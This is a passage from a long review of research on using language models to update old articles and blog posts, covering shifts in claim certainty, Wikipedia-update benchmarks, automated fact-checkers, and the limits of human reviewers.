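The models often changed the certainty of findings at higher rates when they rewrote them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 55.7% of the findings and GPT-5.4 for 46.1%. The same judge found such changes in 23.9% of the versions human journalists published, although the journalists had more context and weren't doing quite the same task.

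Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. But judging by its figures, GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. So a publisher can't correct for these changes by assuming that every model exaggerates.

Rates were lower when models worked on whole documents, a task closer to updating a post. In academic abstracts, 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less reliable because Belem and colleagues hadn't checked this version of their method against human readers. Still, at least one claim in a post with ten hedged claims would probably become more or less certain.

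Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty helped only a little, reducing the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but an individual author's claim could still end up too strong.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. To avoid this drift, update software should start each time from the author's original, not the previous machine update.

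### Old opinions

The Fund post ends with a forecast: "I think the Fund will probably be working in a second country by 2024." Any of these edits could pass for routine tidying in 2026:

| Edited sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The Fund will be working in a second country by 2024." | A personal guess has become a statement of fact. |
| "Experts expected the Fund to be working in a second country by 2024." | The author's view now belongs to unnamed experts. |
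| "I thought the Fund would be working in a second country by 2024." | The tense is right, but "probably" has gone, so the author looks more mistaken if it didn't happen. |
| "I think the Fund will probably be working in a second country by 2028." | The author never made this forecast. |

The last edit does the most harm because it invents a current belief for a real person. The author may have lost faith in the Fund since 2019, or may not have thought about it for years. No fetched page can settle this, since even proof that the Fund is about to expand wouldn't show what the author thinks of its chances.

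The experiments on hedges and student essays make errors like these plausible, but none tested whether models present an old opinion as a current one. Abdulhai and colleagues measured a fall in pronouns, which is a warning sign because "I" is often the only word that marks a sentence as someone's view.

An opinion can become misleading even if the model doesn't change it. Suppose a post from 2019 says "I think this is the best lamp charity to give to." If the publisher changes the date at the top to December 2026, readers will reasonably take the sentence as the author's current recommendation. Keeping the original date beside the new one would prevent that misreading.

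## Tests of systems that update existing articles

Research on updating existing articles mostly uses Wikipedia, because its public edit history shows what people changed and when. These tests resemble a machine update more closely than tests of summaries or search answers do. However, a system can score well on some of them while adding false statements.

### Rewriting an article from supplied evidence

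Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021) formally defined the task in *FRUIT*. The model receives an old article and a set of new statements about its subject, and must produce an updated article. The new statements must support anything the model adds, and it should keep the old content except where they contradict it. It may ignore new statements that don't matter.

Logan and colleagues built test cases by comparing the introductions of English Wikipedia articles on two dates. As evidence, they used text and table rows about the same subject that had been added to other Wikipedia articles between those dates. This evidence supported only about a third of the human updates. Some of the rest were style changes, but others added facts from elsewhere, and the researchers warn that a model trained on such examples can learn to invent facts. For the final test, annotators spent about 500 hours removing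 unsupported claims from 914 updates.

ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with a human-written version, barely separated a model trained for the task from a program that copied the old article unchanged. The model scored 78.6 and the copy scored 78.1, because most of an article stays the same after an update. Logan and colleagues therefore scored only the sentences that changed.

They also counted unsupported entity tokens, which are words in names and similar specifics that appear in the model's changes but in neither the old article nor the evidence. If a model wrote that the Pellam Lamp Fund has an office in Leeds, and neither the post nor the evidence mentioned Leeds, "Leeds" would count. T5, a Google model of the time, produced 2.67 such tokens per update without evidence and still produced 2.34 with it.

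The researchers' own model, EDIT5, did better, with a count of 1.58 for its largest version. It writes a short marker in place of each sentence it keeps, and cites its evidence before writing each change. Both features reduced the count, and citing the evidence reduced it more.

Counting unsupported names can miss serious errors. "In 2023 Miriam Tolland replaced Jonas Feld" contains no unsupported names, although it reverses what happened. Logan and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on names can overstate faithfulness for this reason. They also read 100 of the largest EDIT5 model's outputs. In 50, the evidence supported every change. The model added at least one unsupported claim in 35, or about 41% of the articles it changed, and changed nothing in 14.

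Wrong numbers and dates were the most common problem, affecting 21 articles. Fourteen articles contained claims unrelated to the evidence, and 11 distorted the evidence; some had more than one kind of error. In one example, the evidence included a table showing that Holli Sullivan became Indiana's secretary of state on March 16, 2021. EDIT5 wrote that the governor had appointed her in January 2020 to replace someone who announced her resignation in February 2021. An attentive reader could notice that these dates conflict without seeing the evidence. The model also left the article's first sentence unchanged, so it still described Sullivan as a state representative.

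In another experiment, the researchers used the human update to tell a smaller version of EDIT5 which sentences to change and which evidence to use. Its changes came closer to the human ones, but unsupported tokens rose from 1.54 to 2.42. The model may simply have written more, but being told to change a particular sentence may also have encouraged it to invent details, as a request for an update can.

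EDIT5 is now obsolete, so the 35 errors in 100 articles do not predict the error rate of current models. The test was also easier than updating articles in practice because it supplied evidence from Wikipedia instead of requiring the model to search for it.

### Adding the search

*WINELL* (Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for news about a Wikipedia article's subject and suggests edits to human editors. The system first has GPT-4.1 read the whole article and write criteria for what belongs in each section. For example, a section on someone's early life should not receive news about their latest contract.

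Three software agents then work in a loop. The Navigator searches for a news story, the Extractor pulls out possible updates and assigns each to a section, and the Aggregator compares them with the section's current content. The Aggregator can ignore an update, add it or use it to replace existing text. If the update is trivial or a duplicate, the Navigator changes its next search. Finally, a small model trained on past human edits writes the change into the relevant paragraph.

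The researchers tested the writing step separately on over 600 edits. They counted how many words each model changed, how many of the key facts it included, and how much commentary it copied from the news text:

| Editor | Words changed | Key facts included | Commentary included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 110.1 | 95.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 91.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 80.0% | 32.5% |
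| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human edits | 49.8 | 91.7% | 18.7% |
| Human editors | 62.9 | 100% | 0% |

The human editors score perfectly by definition, because the key facts are those the editor used and the commentary is what the editor left out. GPT-4o carried over more than half of the commentary, although the models were instructed to use only objective information. This could do more harm in a blog post than on Wikipedia. If a press release calls the Fund's recovery "inspiring" and the model copies the word, readers will take it as the blogger's own praise.

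Training on human edits seems to help a great deal, but the test probably overstates how well the trained models perform. Many of the pages that Wikipedia editors had cited were missing or unreadable, so GPT-4o wrote a plausible news paragraph, with commentary, for each edit. The training examples came from the same process, so the trained models may have learned to recognize how GPT-4o pads a story, which would help them less with real news.

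None of the three measures would detect an invented date. A model could include every key fact, leave out all the commentary, add a false sentence and still score perfectly on both percentages.

### Counting the human edits that the system also found

To test the complete system, Gangi Reddy and colleagues ran it on 45 popular Wikipedia pages for successive two-week periods in 2024. They then compared its suggestions with more than 1,400 factual edits that people made to the same pages that year. GPT-4o split each human edit into atomic facts, and the score for an edit *h* with *k* facts was:

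coverage(*h*) = (1/*k*) × Σ max entail(*c*, *e*)

The sum runs over the facts *c* in the human edit. For each fact, entail(*c*, *e*) is 1 if the machine edit *e* implies it and 0 if not. The maximum is over all the machine's edits, so a fact counts as covered if at least one of them implies it. When the system updated Lewis Hamilton's page with his move to Ferrari, it included three of the four facts in the human edit and scored 0.75.

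"Soft" coverage accepts a matching fact anywhere in the article, while "hard" coverage requires it in the section the human editor chose.

| Version | Hard coverage | Soft coverage | Correct section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| Without section criteria | 15.2% | 33.0% | 28.6% |
| With a single search query | 9.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| With the pages that human editors cited | 30.6% | 62.2% | 41.4% |

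Supplying the pages that the human editors had used raised soft coverage from 34.4% to 62.2% (last row), which suggests that finding the right page is a large part of the problem. Even with those pages, the system still missed more than a third of the facts. The iterative search mattered far more for coverage than the section criteria did.

Coverage does not measure whether the system's other edits are true. Because the formula takes the best match for each fact, adding a thousand false edits to WINELL's output might raise its coverage slightly but could never lower it. Low coverage isn't evidence of false edits either, because the system gets no credit for a good update that no human editor made.

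The better evidence on quality comes from five experienced Wikipedia editors who judged 100 of the suggested edits. They accepted 68% unchanged, accepted 29% with revisions and rejected 3%. The most common complaint was about style or clarity. These results are encouraging, but they measure whether an edit looks acceptable. The editors saw the section before and after the change, with the cited article "if necessary". The researchers don't report checking every new fact against its source, so the 68% could include edits with errors, such as a wrong date, that an editor approved without opening the article.

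Gangi Reddy and colleagues expect WINELL to work equally well on less popular pages, where they think it could be more useful. The greater usefulness is plausible, but expecting it to work equally well seems optimistic, because the tested pages were about people and organizations in the news and had at least 25 human edits during the year. A search for the Fund, by contrast, might find only the outdated directory.

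### Sorting claims before rewriting

In software development, a pull request is a proposed change that other programmers can inspect before it becomes part of the program. Martin and Van Durme apply the idea to documents with Knowledge Pull Requests. Their method splits both the existing document and the new sources into atomic claims, then compares each source claim with those already in the document. For the Fund, the results might look like this:

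| Claim from a fetched page | Label | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The Fund gives lamps to schoolchildren | Covered | The software drops it |
| Jonas Feld directs the Fund | Conflicting | The software flags it for a person, because the post names Tolland |
| The Fund repairs broken lamps | Absent | The software adds it to a suitable section if it is relevant |

The model then rewrites only the sections that receive new claims. The reviewer gets a change log containing a list of the proposed claims and a diff of the text, and so can check whether the Fund repairs lamps separately from whether the new sentence reads well. The reviewer can also restore a claim that the software dropped.

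The sorting depends on accurate extraction. A checking model judged that 10.0% of claims extracted from English sentences contained information missing from the sentence, compared with 9.2% of claims extracted from other languages directly into English. Some of these additions may be harmless, because the extractor was given the whole paragraph and could replace "she" with a name, while the checking model was given only one sentence. But any information invented at this stage enters the change log as a claim from a source.

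Martin and Van Durme first tested the method on 599 English Wikipedia articles, adding information from the versions in other languages. They compared it with plain rewriting, which gives the model the raw source text for each section, and with a version that extracts claims but doesn't filter them. All three methods used the same open model, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | Support for added text | Original claims kept | Source claims added | Correct answers about the original article |
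|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | – | – | – | 92.0% |
| Plain rewriting | 0.837 | 0.946 | 0.716 | 87.6% |
| Claims without filtering | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.786 | 88.0% |
| Knowledge Pull Requests | 0.878 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 87.7% |

Extracting claims improved the updates, and filtering the claims improved them further, mostly by getting more of the new information into the article. Seven models answered questions about facts from the other languages with an average accuracy of 69.2% when they used the updated articles, compared with 48.4% after plain rewriting and 29.5% with the original English article.

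The last column of the table shows that accuracy on questions about the original article fell from 92.0% to 87.7%, so wrong answers rose from 8.0% to 12.3%. Martin and Van Durme don't consider this a meaningful loss, since all three methods had it. But readers who wanted only what the article already contained would still get about 50% more wrong answers. Damage to the old sentences is probably not the main reason, because 97.3% of the original text survived word for word. The articles also became 2.3 times as long on average, which gives a model more text to search and more similar facts to confuse.

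### Updating a report with later documents

The second test is closer to updating an old post. It uses material from a research competition that Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*. The collection has about a million news stories in each of four languages, along with requests for reports on particular subjects. Human assessors read relevant stories and wrote "nuggets", which are questions and answers covering the facts a good report should contain.

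Martin and Van Durme divided the relevant documents for each subject into two rounds. The model wrote a report from the first round and then updated it with the second. In the "temporal" variant, the second round held the later half of the documents. In the "conflict" variant, documents with different or complementary answers went into different rounds. In the "balanced" variant, each round contained about the same number of nuggets. Martin and Van Durme compared their method with plain rewriting and with regeneration, which discards the first report and writes a new one from all the documents.

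| Variant | Method | Precision | First-round facts included | Second-round facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | From scratch | 0.882 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| Temporal | Plain rewriting | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.632 |
| Temporal | Knowledge Pull Requests | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| Conflict | From scratch | 0.875 | 0.456 | 0.286 |
| Conflict | Plain rewriting | 0.666 | 0.625 | 0.429 |
| Conflict | Knowledge Pull Requests | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.571 |
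| Balanced | From scratch | 0.862 | 0.558 | 0.326 |
| Balanced | Plain rewriting | 0.692 | 0.739 | 0.537 |
| Balanced | Knowledge Pull Requests | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.632 |

A scoring model rates each atomic claim in the updated report from 0 (no support in the source documents) to 1 (full support), and precision is the average of these ratings. A precision of 0.62 means, roughly, that the documents supported 62 of every 100 claims.

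The support rate for the new text was probably below 0.62, because that score covers the whole report, including text kept from the first round. The first report had scored 0.928. Plain rewriting kept nearly all of it and made the text about 4.3 times as long, so the old text was about 23% of the result. If claims were spread evenly through the text and reports grew by a similar amount in the temporal variant, the support rate *x* for the new text follows from 0.23 × 0.928 + 0.77*x* = 0.62, which gives about 0.53. The same calculation gives about 0.68 for Knowledge Pull Requests, so even the better method may have left nearly a third of the new claims unsupported.

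Regeneration from scratch had the highest precision of the three methods, but it included only about half of the first-round facts and 22–33% of the second-round facts. It preserved 37.3% of the first report's wording. Applied to an old post, regeneration would replace the author's text with a short, fairly well-supported machine-written article.

Knowledge Pull Requests beat plain rewriting on every measure in the table, but its reports grew to 4.7 times their original length. Few bloggers would want a 1,000-word post to grow to 4,700 words. Knowledge Pull Requests also needed more separate approvals, about 20 per report compared with 12 or 13 for plain rewriting. On Wikipedia it needed fewer, about 11 compared with 15.

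### How far to trust these scores

Qwen3.5-27B both wrote and scored the updates. This matters more for the scores themselves than for the comparison between methods, because the same model wrote every version. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025), the source of the scoring method, reported that Qwen3.5-27B was right 73.3% of the time when deciding whether a text supports a claim.

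The scores can't easily be corrected for the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly rejected 27% of supported claims would give even a perfect report only about 0.73, yet the first-round reports scored above 0.90, so its mistakes must be unevenly distributed or less common on these reports. The large gap between 0.62 and 0.729 probably reflects a real difference, but the exact values could easily be wrong.

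Precision also doesn't penalize outdated facts, because a claim counts as supported if documents from either round support it. If a first-round document names Tolland as director and a second-round document names Feld, an update that still names Tolland loses no precision. It would lose credit for omitting Feld only if his appointment were among the nuggets.

This is a particular concern because the experiments had no human reviewers. Martin and Van Durme withheld every conflicting claim because they regard deciding which source to believe as an unsolved problem. That avoids adding a false claim from a bad page, but many of the corrections an old post needs conflict with its existing text. Run the same way, the software would add that the Fund repairs lamps and leave the wrong director in place. The results also don't show whether a person with the change log would work faster or find more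 mistakes than one with an ordinary diff, which is the method's main claimed advantage.

The second round of the conflict variant contained an average of only half a new nugget per subject, so its scores are also weak evidence of how well a method adds new information.

Another limitation is that the researchers supplied the relevant documents, so the results don't include search errors. On the other hand, Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might produce fewer unsupported claims.

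### Replacing an old recommendation

A test using clinical guidelines provides some evidence on conflicts and on newer models. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. They gave 14 models each old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance.

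Given the right evidence, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. It was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases. For example, an answer might mention that a treatment is now for fewer patients but leave out one of the conditions.

Zeng and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of the cases in which one recommendation replaced another, but fully incorporated the change in only 41.1% of them. Instructing it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on full incorporation. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of its answers and found that 144 had not fully incorporated the change and that 61 of those were clinically wrong.

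Not every incomplete answer is an error, and a model both built and graded this benchmark. Guidelines are also more complicated than a change of director. But they resemble the harder parts of an old post, such as a sentence about who can apply for a grant or how strong the evidence for a treatment is. Checking that an update to such a sentence mentions the new rule isn't enough, because the update may also have kept an old condition or left out a new one.

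### Which mistakes the scores would reveal

The three systems' scores can't be ranked against each other, because each measures something different. Applying each automatic measure to the same invented mistakes makes the differences clearer:

| Mistake in the updated post | FRUIT's unsupported entity tokens | WINELL's coverage | Precision in Knowledge Pull Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented office in Leeds | Higher count | No change | Lower score |
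| "Tolland replaced Feld" | No change | Lower if a human editor recorded the true order | Lower score |
| Tolland still named as the current director | No change | Lower if a human editor corrected it | No change if an old source supports it |

Although EDIT5 is the oldest of the three models, the inspection of its outputs is still the most direct evidence on false additions, because people compared each output with its source evidence. WINELL is the only one tested with a live search, and its results are most useful as evidence of how much news such a search misses. The experiments with Knowledge Pull Requests are good evidence for sorting claims before rewriting, at least with the model tested, but much weaker evidence that the result is safe to publish.

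None of the tests covers a personal post. Wikipedia articles and news reports rarely contain sentences like "I think the Fund will probably be working in a second country by 2024", so the tests don't measure whether a system would leave such a forecast alone. They also measure additions to a document better than they measure the kind of gradual damage that DELEGATE-52 found over repeated edits.

*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) tests a newer system that does handle repeated updates. Models updated machine-written research reports once a year from 2016 to 2025. With open models, successive versions were far more alike than reports written afresh each year (0.68 compared with 0.13 on a measure of textual overlap), and updating used a third fewer tokens. A model judged the reports' overall quality to be about the same. But the researchers didn't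 separately test whether sources supported the updated claims. High continuity is only good if the old text is right, since an error from 2017 could survive until 2025.

Their system also saves a copy of each source and fetches the page again before the next update. It asks a model to look for changed claims only if the new page is less than 90% similar to the saved copy, character by character. This saves money but could miss small changes that matter to an old post. If the Fund's staff page is 2,000 characters long and its staff number changes from 14 to nine, the two copies will be more than 99% identical, so the system won't ask the model to check the page.

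## Checking an update before it is published

A publisher can have a program compare a machine update with web pages, then have a person approve or reject the result. Both checks catch many errors, but the program can accept a false claim if a page it relies on is wrong, and the reviewer can approve one because it is written confidently.

### From a new sentence to a verdict

A checker first splits the update into atomic claims. Any claim it misses here goes unchecked, so *Features as Rewards* (2026) deliberately extracts too many candidates, including names, dates, numbers and citations. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. "Feld became director in 2023, and the staff shrank to nine as a result" might become one claim about Feld and another about the staff. A page could support both, and the checker would never examine whether Feld's appointment caused the staff to shrink.

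Next, the checker looks for the passages that best match each claim, in the pages the update cites or through a new search. A model then judges whether the passages support the claim. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the model receives the claim with five sentences of evidence and must answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". It is instructed not to use outside knowledge and to watch for numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

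Suppose an update to the post about the Pellam Lamp Fund makes five new claims:

| Claim in the update | Best passage found | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feld became director in 2023 | "Jonas Feld became director in 2023" (the Fund's website) | Supported | True |
| The Fund has 20 staff | "Staff: 20" (the directory) | Supported | False |
| Families pay for the lamps | "Every lamp is free" (the Fund's website) | Contradicted | False |
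| The Fund has an office in Leeds | None | Not enough evidence | False |
| Tolland left in 2023 | None | Not enough evidence | True |

The software accepts the supported claims and flags the rest for a person to check. This keeps the invented office out of the update, but it also accepts the directory's wrong staff number and delays a true statement about Tolland.

Models sometimes confuse a lack of evidence with a contradiction. *LLMpedia* (2026), which presents an encyclopedia written from a model's memory, instructs its checker to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention a claim. Without that rule, a naive checker treats unmentioned claims as contradicted and marks too many claims false. When software checks the author's own sentences, a page that contradicts a sentence may be a reason to change it, but a lack of evidence is a reason to leave it alone.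 A new sentence should stay out of the post in either case until someone finds support for it.

### Why a supported claim can be false

A checker that compares an update with its fetched pages measures faithfulness to those pages, so it correctly marks "20 staff" as supported. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of check for research reports because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A source for a charity's staff numbers may have the same problems.

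A passage can also mislead when read apart from its page, because it may describe a different subject with the same name or an earlier year. The checker can notice such problems only if it receives the page's title, site and date along with the matching sentence.

Searching the web again might turn up a better source, but the result then depends on where the checker looks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that when researchers checked the same machine-written biographies against the web and against Wikipedia, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Some of the remaining claims may have rested on bad web pages, but an encyclopedia article also leaves out much that is true.

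This is a particular problem for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper to the encyclopedia project, audits 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share it found to be false stayed under 2%. Claims that can't be verified may still be false, so the audit doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model wasn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. A publisher with many posts about small charities should expect many flags that show only that the checker found no useful page.

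A single score for the whole update can hide a serious error. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives examples in which checkers counted empty statements, repetitions and irrelevant facts as supported claims. If nine of an update's ten claims are supported and one is false, the update scores 90%. Adding ten uncontroversial claims about the usefulness of reading lamps would raise the score to 95%, with the false claim still in the update.

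### How accurate checkers are

In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), most automatic detectors were right about 50% of the time, or roughly chance, when they judged whether a summary contained a hallucination. But the researchers had chosen summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the test contained few easy cases.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares detectors on FaithBench and three other collections of summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it accepts. Guessing scores 50%. The best average across the four collections was 77.4%, from GPT-4o judging whole summaries. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged them claim by claim with a different prompt. Splitting a text into claims therefore doesn't always make a checker more accurate, but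 it does show a reviewer where to look.

On FaithBench alone, the best of these detectors scored 68.8%. FaithJudge, which shows a model how people marked other summaries of the same article, scored 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. Asking four models to vote scored 80.2%.

Those detectors were given the source text. Huang and colleagues tested checkers that had to find their own evidence for 621 sentences from research reports. They counted a sentence as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was inconclusive.

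| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Share of supported sentences it accepted | Share of accepted sentences that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

SAFE splits a text into facts, searches Google for each one and checks it against the short extracts in the results. FIRE keeps searching until it is confident. About 60% of the sentences tested were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have matched FIRE and beaten SAFE. Checkers that rely on extracts often reject a good claim because they can't find one sentence that states it. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted almost every supported sentence, but a third of the sentences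 it accepted were unsupported.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report for context, summarizes the documents it finds and generates follow-up questions about them. Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because experts changed earlier versions of the test's labels when they accepted corrections it had proposed. But its verdicts also matched 84.6% of the existing labels in SciFact, a separate collection of scientific claims.

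Thorough checking is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost an estimated $1.16 per sentence. At that rate, checking an update with 20 claims would cost about $23, more than 30 times the highest estimate Unstale's developer gives for rewriting a 1,000-word article. Checking sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Fact-checking against the open web

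Finding the right evidence seems to be harder than judging it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on four collections of claims. Two Llama models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by human annotators than with documents from a search.

A model can check claims less accurately with poor evidence than with none. On social media claims about climate change, the larger Llama model scored 19.4 points lower with search results than without them. In a small test on 63 claims, Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, judged 81.0% correctly with no evidence, 38.1% with retrieved evidence and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence. The high score without evidence suggests that the model had learned many of the answers in training or could guess them from the wording. Neither would help much in checking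 the Fund's current staff number.

A checker that works well on one subject also may not work well on another. The best checker for expert-written scientific claims scored 0.70 on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible verdict, but only 0.31 on the climate claims. A publisher should therefore test a checker on posts from its own archive.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, on more than 6,000 claims. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of those articles raised their main score by 233% on average.

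DeVerna and colleagues take this as evidence for supplying models with carefully chosen sources. That is probably good advice, but each summary also included PolitiFact's verdict. Once the software had found the right article, the model only had to copy the verdict, and nobody has written such verdicts for the Fund.

Some claims have to be checked by calculation rather than by finding a matching sentence in a source. To check whether the Fund is one of the ten largest lamp charities, a program might have to query a regulator's database. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims of this kind, and more than half scored below 55%. The models were also poor at flagging claims that the data couldn't settle.

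### What a fairly good checker would miss

Suppose a publisher adds 20 new claims to an old post. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the rate found in the audit of Google's AI Overviews, and errors are independent, the chance that the post contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%.

Now suppose the publisher uses a checker that catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, higher than the best four-collection average above.

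| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1,540 | 660 | 2,200 |
| Supported claims | 890 | 16,910 | 17,800 |
| All claims | 2,430 | 17,570 | 20,000 |

If reviewers remove every unsupported claim that the checker flags, the share of unsupported claims falls from 11% to under 4%. That still leaves 660 unsupported claims, and about half of the posts contain at least one. Reviewers also have to look at 890 supported claims that the checker flags by mistake. The 660 don't include claims that accurately repeat an error on a page, since the checker correctly labels those as supported.

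Automatically publishing the posts with no flags would cover only about 75 of the 1,000 posts, and about 40 of those would still contain an unsupported claim. If errors cluster in a few posts, as they did in the audit, more posts would be clean, but the total of 660 would stay the same.

If a better writing model left only 2% of the claims unsupported, the same checker would correctly flag 280 claims and wrongly flag 980. It would miss only 120 unsupported claims, but nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong, and reviewers might learn to dismiss them.

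Checking only the flagged claims mainly saves time. If each claim takes a person three minutes, checking all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours, while checking the 2,430 flagged ones would take about 122.

### What human reviewers miss

Three minutes may be enough to confirm a director's name, but harder claims take much longer. Huang and colleagues spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims from research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of review.

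Those reviewers were unreliable despite their expertise. They had doctoral-level training, worked on reports in their own fields, and knew that the claims included hidden tests they had to pass to receive full payment. Working without help, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. About four in five test claims were unsupported, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored around 80%. Many of the reviewers' mistakes must therefore have been accepting unsupported claims.

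*GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 academic reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is tiny, but these reviewers' job is to find mistakes. Most people who review updates to old posts probably have less incentive to check, and a blogger approving one between other tasks may well open even fewer links.

A diff, the usual review screen, doesn't make checking much easier. It doesn't show whether a source supports the new words, so "The Fund now has nine staff" and "The Fund now has 12 staff" look equally plausible. It also draws attention away from unchanged sentences whose meaning the update has altered. After a full rewrite, a diff may mark so much text that a reviewer overlooks the loss of "I think". A change log would help with some of these problems, but the reviewer would still need to see the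 evidence.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of presenting that evidence. Participants judged answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened species. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and another a model's explanation of the answer.

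People worked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. The model's explanations also saved time, but people who read them trusted the answers more and were less likely to spot errors. For more complicated answers, the full article may have been better. This suggests that review software should show "nine staff" beside the paragraph it came from, with a link to the whole page, instead of an explanation of why the number is right.

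The experiment may overstate the danger of explanations in general, because the researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Asking it to explain any problems with the answer might have had a different effect.

### When a wrong summary changes what people remember

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a reviewer who knows the subject will notice a false statement. The paper examines how accurately AI systems summarize a video, and whether a wrong summary affects the memory of people who have watched it.

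The first part of the study used two short animated clips in which a red car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The clips are almost identical, but the junction has a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized both clips five times. Their instructions were to write at least 300 words of factual, neutral description with no speculation or invented facts.

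Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The researchers found critical inaccuracies in 65% of the summaries and added material, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians, in 60%. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

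These rates don't show how often machine updates contain errors, because the models were describing video and the sample was 20 summaries of nearly the same event.

The memory experiment is more relevant. Of the 331 adults who completed it, 328 passed the attention checks. Participants watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. Some summaries named the right sign and others the wrong one. Participants then took a 12-question test about the clip, with two possible answers to each question.

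Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly identified the sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. If the groups were about the same size, the lower figure isn't clearly different from 50%, though SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss. The difference of almost 39 percentage points between the groups is much too large to be chance. Participants still remembered other things well, and 96.6% knew whether the scene took place by day or at night.

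Labeling a summary as AI-written didn't protect participants from its errors. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect on memory was the same whether participants believed an AI system or a person had written the summary. People who were familiar with AI or distrusted it were just as susceptible. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, AI summaries influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful.

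The result doesn't prove that the false sign replaced the real one in people's memories. Someone who had forgotten the sign could have relied on the summary. The timing may also have contributed, because participants in the new study read the summary shortly before the test. In 1978 experiments on stop and yield signs, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the test than just after the event.

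Two other features of the study are reasons for caution in applying it to text. Sim and colleagues edited AI-written summaries to name the wrong sign, so the experiment didn't test errors that the models had made themselves. More importantly, participants had to answer from memory, whereas someone reviewing an old post can reread the original and open the fetched pages.

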